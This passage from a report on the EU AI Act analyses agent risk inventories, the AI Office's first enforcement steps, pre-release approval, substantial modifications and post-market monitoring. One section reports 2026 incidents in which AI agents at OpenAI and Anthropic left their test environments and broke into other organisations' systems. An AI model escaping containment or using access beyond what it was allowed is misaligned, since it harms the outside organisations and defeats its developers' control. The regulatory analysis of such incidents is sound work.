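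They conclude that a provider's first task is a complete inventory of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. For a recruitment agent, part of it might look like this, with examples of limits that an assessor could check:

| Action | Connected system | Possible harm | Limit to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants | Applicant database | An unfair ranking | It can read only the files for this vacancy |
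| Books interviews | Calendar | An applicant loses a slot | It can offer times but not cancel interviews |
| Sends rejections | Email | A wrong decision becomes final | A recruiter must release each message |
| Questions applicants by chat | Website | The agent asks about pregnancy or health | A separate filter blocks such questions |

The inventory matters because nobody can test every course of action. If an agent has ten tools and takes five steps, it can use them in 100,000 different sequences, before counting what it writes at each step. The limits in the last column are much easier to verify.

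The inventory is much harder to complete for a general office agent. A manager might ask the agent to "fill the vacancy", and it might rank the applicants as one of its steps, although neither its provider nor the manager chose a CV-ranking tool. It is unclear whether that request makes the employer a provider under Article 25. A provider whose terms exclude recruitment should therefore also make the agent refuse recruitment tasks, and an assessor could test whether it refuses indirect requests.

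Nannini and colleagues' most far-reaching conclusion is that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour changes in use in ways that cannot be traced, which they call "untraceable behavioral drift". For example, a recruitment agent might keep notes on which candidates a recruiter liked and consult them in later rounds. After a year, its rankings could depend on hundreds of notes that no tester has seen. If the provider logs the notes and can restore an earlier state, it can find out what changed and repeat its tests. Otherwise, the test results in its file apply only to an earlier version of the agent.

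The conclusion is persuasive, but it is narrower than a ban on high-risk agents. Article 15 contains rules for systems that keep learning, so the Act allows some change. A provider can avoid much of the difficulty by keeping the model version fixed and clearing the agent's memory after each vacancy. This makes the agent less useful, but that loss is reasonable when the agent helps decide who gets a job.

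Whether the technical standards will help is disputed. Nannini and colleagues, working from drafts as of January 2026, understood each standard to cover agents within its own subject. They note that the cybersecurity draft identifies open-ended code execution as a risk. The Future Society, a think tank whose report they cite, expected that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". As of early 2026, the AI Office had not published guidance specifically on agents.

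### The AI Office's first cases

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through the AI Office. It can request information, seek access to models and recall them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can also evaluate a model, require its developer to reduce a risk, and fine the developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Restricting or recalling a model could affect every tool that runs on it, so the CV-tool provider needs a fallback.

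According to Mätzler, the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on the requests, reports more than 30 recipients.

In two incidents in the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and one of Anthropic's gained access to the systems of three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient,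 according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The office's questions to developers of the most advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

Stanciuc reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), citing Bloomberg, that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. As of 6 December, it had not opened them. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

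Both incidents happened during testing, which the Act may not cover. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 2(6) excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Some lawyers conclude that the AI Office has no authority over the incidents.

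There are several answers to this:

- The Commission considers that a model's life cycle begins with its main training run, and that the developer's duties apply throughout that cycle.
- The Code treats different versions of a model together where they contribute to the same systemic risk, including versions with few or no safeguards. A test version of a model already on sale could therefore fall under the rules.
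- Purely internal use is outside the Act only on two conditions, according to Weil, a law firm. The model must not be essential for providing a product or service, and it must not affect individuals' rights.

Before the incidents, Pistillo (2025) examined for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. His paper, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, finds four readings under which it does and tests them against the research exemptions. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because it is only used internally.

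The exemption is strongest for an experimental model that the company never releases and does not rely on for its products. That could help OpenAI, because its technical report, quoted by Andrš, says that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. The Commission would have a better case if it could show that the same weak containment also affected models on sale, or that the research model was essential to making them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

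The Act's exemption in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing "in real world conditions". It would be hard to argue that this exclusion applies to an agent that escapes, because the phrase refers to planned trials of a system's intended purpose. Still, an exemption that protects research in a sealed laboratory makes little sense once the experiment has damaged somebody else's computers.

### Should the strongest models need approval before release?

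EU law requires an outside check of software that detects tumours on X-rays, but not of a model that could help someone attack a hospital's network. The strongest reason to require one for such models is that some harm cannot be undone. Regulators can order a company to recall X-ray software, but they cannot retrieve every copy of a model once people have downloaded its weights. A flaw in a popular model could also affect thousands of products. Under the present rules, the company that profits from releasing a model decides whether the risk is acceptable.

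The main difficulty is deciding what standard a model would have to meet. A regulator can compare X-ray software with radiologists, but there is no agreed measure of how much risk of losing control of a model is acceptable. An approval based on weak tests might give customers and governments false confidence. It would also delay useful models, including safer replacements for those already on sale, and some developers might release their models elsewhere first.

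The AI Office would also need far more people. When the Code appeared, the experts who had drafted its safety chapter called for 100 staff in the office's AI safety unit and much faster, better-paid recruitment. They had assumed that the systemic risk rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, few enough to supervise closely, but they warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations could soon cover hundreds of models.

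Approval before release would not have prevented the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, because both happened during testing. To catch such cases, an authority would have to inspect, before the most dangerous tests begin, how developers contain their models. That would require a clearer rule on research than the one now in dispute.

An approval rule limited to models that reach a new risk tier would be easier to defend than one for every large model. Developers could send the Model Report a month before releasing such a model, and the AI Office could stop the release if the evidence did not support the developer's decision. Most updates would go ahead without delay. Because a developer could try to define its tiers so that no model reached a new one, the AI Office would have to approve the tiers too.

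## When does a change after sale require a new assessment?

The assessment of the X-ray software covers one version. A year after the first sale, the provider may have fixed security faults, retrained the model and added functions, so the test results on file may no longer match the software radiologists use. Providers would put off even security fixes if every update needed a new assessment, but without any reassessment a provider could replace the approved version with a riskier one a week later.

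### The rule on substantial modifications

Article 43 of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the provider only updates a copy that a customer already uses. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the Act's technical requirements or alter the system's intended purpose.

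Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after sale are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 explains "learning" as automatic adaptation. The X-ray provider retrains its model by hand twice a year, so its software probably does not "learn" in this sense. Retraining that the provider has planned is still not a substantial modification, because Article 3(23) excludes planned changes to any high-risk system.

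It is less clear when an unplanned change "affects" compliance. The recital covers any change that "may affect" it, and gives a new operating system as an example. Read literally, the recital would require a new assessment if the X-ray software moved from Windows to Linux, even if every output stayed the same. Under the Commission's Blue Guide on product rules, from which the concept comes, the test is instead whether the change creates a new kind of hazard or raises the level of risk. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank in a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported, compares the two approaches and notes that under the Blue Guide a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

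### Four changes to the X-ray software

A security patch usually counts as maintenance. If a provider replaces a faulty component that opens image files, for example, it can run several thousand images through both versions and check that the outputs are identical. It should also check whether the patch creates new routes for an attacker, a test that CERRE takes from the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act. If the outputs match and the patch creates no new routes, no new assessment is needed.

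Retraining on new images is the disputed case. Emergo by UL (2025), a consultancy, warns that it may trigger an assessment under both the AI Act and medical device law. Suppose retraining raises the share of tumours the software finds from 90% to 92% overall, but lowers it from 88% to 83% in patients under 50. The provider could argue that the software still complies because it meets the 80% minimum set for every age group. But the risk to patients under 50 has increased, which suggests a substantial modification under the Blue Guide's test. CERRE wants official guidance to base the decision on whether a change significantly affects performance, bias or robustness, with numerical thresholds where feasible.

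Extending the software from X-rays to CT scans clearly alters its intended purpose. Whether a smaller extension does so depends on how the provider described that purpose, which includes the context and conditions of use. If the instructions limit the software to adults, offering it for children alters the purpose. If they mention only "patients", the provider can argue that the purpose is unchanged, even if its tests included no children.

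The fourth change is an adjustment to the threshold at which the software raises an alarm. If the provider planned the adjustment and tested the whole range in the first assessment, this is not a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if a hospital moves the threshold outside that range. Under Article 25(1)(b), anyone other than the original provider who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. CERRE asks whether a customer can do this merely by using the vendor's settings page. A provider can prevent the problem by blocking settings it has not tested.

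*Article 96* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which it planned to develop during 2026. CERRE recommends lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, similar to those for medical software. It also wants the guidelines to cover changes outside the code, such as a new arrangement for human oversight.

### Is it still the same system?

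Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, connects the rule to an old philosophical question: when does a thing that changes remain the same thing? Ferrario's answer for AI systems depends on three features:

- the function the system is designed to perform;
- its "trustworthiness profile", the requirements that define proper functioning in its setting, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability;
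- its "trustworthiness level", a combined measure of how well it meets those requirements at a given time.

A system remains the same if all three stay the same. Ferrario describes a hypothetical hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After a disease outbreak among older people, the provider retrains it every night for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new type of explanation. Accuracy holds steady, so the provider insists it is the same system. Under Ferrario's test, it is a different system because the new constraints and explanations altered the profile, unless the original documentation provided for the changes.

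| Change to the X-ray software | Under the Act | On Ferrario's test |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch with identical outputs | Probably no new assessment | Same system |
| Retraining that helps most patients but harms some | Disputed | Depends on how the combined level weighs the groups |
| Extension to CT scans | New assessment | New system if its function is to flag tumours "on X-rays", less clear if "on medical images" |
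| Alarm threshold moved within the planned range | No new assessment | Same system |

The test therefore works best where the Act is already fairly clear. If it were applied strictly, every improvement would also count as a new system. Ferrario avoids this by grouping trustworthiness levels into a few bands, like the stars in a car safety rating, and would consider reassessment only when a system changes band.

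The bands could hide the problem in the retraining example. If software at first finds 90% of tumours in both younger and older patients, and later finds 84% in one group and 96% in the other, its average is still 90% when the groups are weighted equally. Ferrario accepts that a temporary decline in one respect may be tolerable if the others remain strong, but the Act's requirements apply separately, so good accuracy cannot make up for poor oversight or security. The proposal is more useful where it says providers should state the purpose precisely and report measurable levels from the start, because otherwise nobody can tell how much a later version has changed.

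### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration can already approve a plan for foreseeable updates together with a medical device. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, provided the device keeps its intended use.

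The EU has a similar option. According to RAPS's *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI*, if the manufacturer determined a change in advance and the initial assessment covered it, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group considers it neither a substantial modification under the AI Act nor a change to the certified device. For other changes, OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* advises manufacturers to apply separate tests under the AI Act and device law, because device law has its own concept of a significant change. For instance, an update that stopped the device from logging some events could breach the AI Act without making the device less safe.

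Annex IV of the AI Act requires the technical documentation to describe the planned changes and the technical means of keeping the system compliant. The X-ray provider's plan might contain the following (the figures are invented).

| | Retraining | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What may change | The model's parameters, using X-rays from the same types of machine | Any setting from 0.30 to 0.40 |
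| Test | 1,000 tumours from hospitals whose images the provider kept out of training | Both ends of the range and several points between, on the same images |
| Limit | No patient group more than two percentage points below the first assessed version | At least 90% of tumours found, and false alarms on at most 5% of healthy images |
| If the test fails | Keep the old model | Keep the old setting |

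If each update were compared only with the previous version and could be two points worse, five updates could lower the detection rate by ten points without breaking the limit. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reviews of whether small updates have together become a substantial modification, but warns that these would add work. Comparing every version with the first assessed version would catch much of this drift with little extra work.

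A plan for changing one product may also fail to cover effects on another. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery, a second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide when to sound an alarm on the ward. The first provider recalibrates its system under an approved plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The same score now means something different, so the other two systems may receive inputs outside the range their providers tested. No provider has substantially modified its system, yet the patient may be less safe. The first provider's plan should therefore require the provider to warn hospitals before changing what a score means.

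CERRE notes that if the X-ray provider trials a retrained model on a random 5% of a hospital's images, this could count either as research or as use of a modified system. The provider can reduce the legal and medical risk by running the new model in the background while radiologists see only the approved version's output.

A notified body can reject a vague plan for the X-ray software, but the CV-tool provider both writes and assesses its own plan, so it has an incentive to describe future changes as broadly as possible. A plan "to improve the model periodically" should not count, because nobody can assess a change without knowing what may change and within what limits.

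### Systems already on sale

Many systems will have no first assessment to compare with, because the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system first sold before their start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards (Article 111(2), as amended in 2026). The rules start on 2 December 2027 for the CV-ranking tool and 2 August 2028 for the X-ray software.

Recital 39 of the amendment extends the exemption to later copies. If the provider lawfully sells a single copy of the CV-ranking tool on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model to thousands of employers without an assessment. The exemption covers "operators", which include deployers, so its wording would also exempt those employers from the Act's duty to assign trained overseers. The prohibitions in Article 5 still apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but those for the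 private sector have no such deadline.

The legislators wanted to give providers enough time and to clarify which systems the exemption covers. There is a practical case for including later copies, because otherwise the provider would have to treat identical software as exempt for one customer and high-risk for the next, depending on the date of sale. A company that designed its product before the rules applied would also have to reassess or withdraw an unchanged product.

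The objection is that the rule rewards early release. A company that rushes out a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 avoids the assessment, while a competitor that spends another month testing for bias has to pay for one. The rule also discourages improvement, because retraining the tool to treat women more fairly might end its exemption. Customers may still prefer an assessed product, and software that never changes will eventually lose buyers, but neither helps an applicant whom the old tool ranks unfairly in 2029. The argument for treating identical copies alike is sound, but it does not justify exempting private employers indefinitely when public authorities have a deadline.

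The limits of the exemption are also uncertain. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant design change with a substantial modification, but whether a change is a substantial modification is judged against the initial assessment, which an exempt system never had. Recital 39 does not explain when two versions belong to the same "type and model". Ferrario had already criticised the Act for giving no test of when two stand-alone systems are the same. If a provider sold a tool under five names with different screens, an authority would have to decide whether one early sale exempts all five versions.

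### How evidence from use leads to changes

For systems the Act does cover, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, and to check that the system still complies. The provider's plan for this monitoring is part of the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, only three months before the rules apply to the CV-ranking tool.

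Missed tumours are hard to monitor, because a patient cleared by both the software and the radiologist may have no further tests for months. One hospital may also have too few cases to reveal a decline. Suppose the detection rate has fallen from 90% to 85%. If the software finds 85 of the 100 tumours at one hospital in a year, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 91%, so the fall could be chance. If ten such hospitals together report 850 out of 1,000, the interval is about 83% to 87%, which is good evidence of a decline. The provider's contracts should therefore require hospitals to send it later diagnoses in a common format, with safeguards for patients' privacy.

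Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only ten for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers of medical devices report deaths and injuries under device law instead. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty's first aim as an early warning system that helps authorities spot harmful patterns. For the CV-ranking tool, this system will work only if someone compares results across many applicants.

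Updating a system quickly after an incident could destroy evidence. Article 73 therefore forbids the provider, while investigating, from altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, unless it first informs the authorities. The provider should keep a copy of the version involved, along with its settings and logs.

If a market surveillance authority finds that a system breaks the rules, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall takes copies back from deployers or disables them. The company has at most 15 working days to act, or less if the relevant product law sets a shorter period, under the text of Article 79 on ai-act-law.eu. If the company does not act adequately, the authority itself restricts or prohibits the system, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 79*. Under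 the European Commission's *Article 82*, an authority must also require action against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk, such as X-ray software that passed its assessment but turns out to endanger patients.

The deadline for correction can conflict with the rule on substantial modifications. If the X-ray provider retrains its model to fix a dangerous weakness, the unplanned change may need a new assessment, which a notified body is unlikely to finish in 15 working days. The provider could argue that the fix only restores the performance originally assessed, but the Act does not expressly exempt such repairs. Returning to an earlier approved version is safer if that version lacks the fault. Otherwise, the provider may have to disable the software, and hospitals would have to read X-rays without it until the new assessment is complete.
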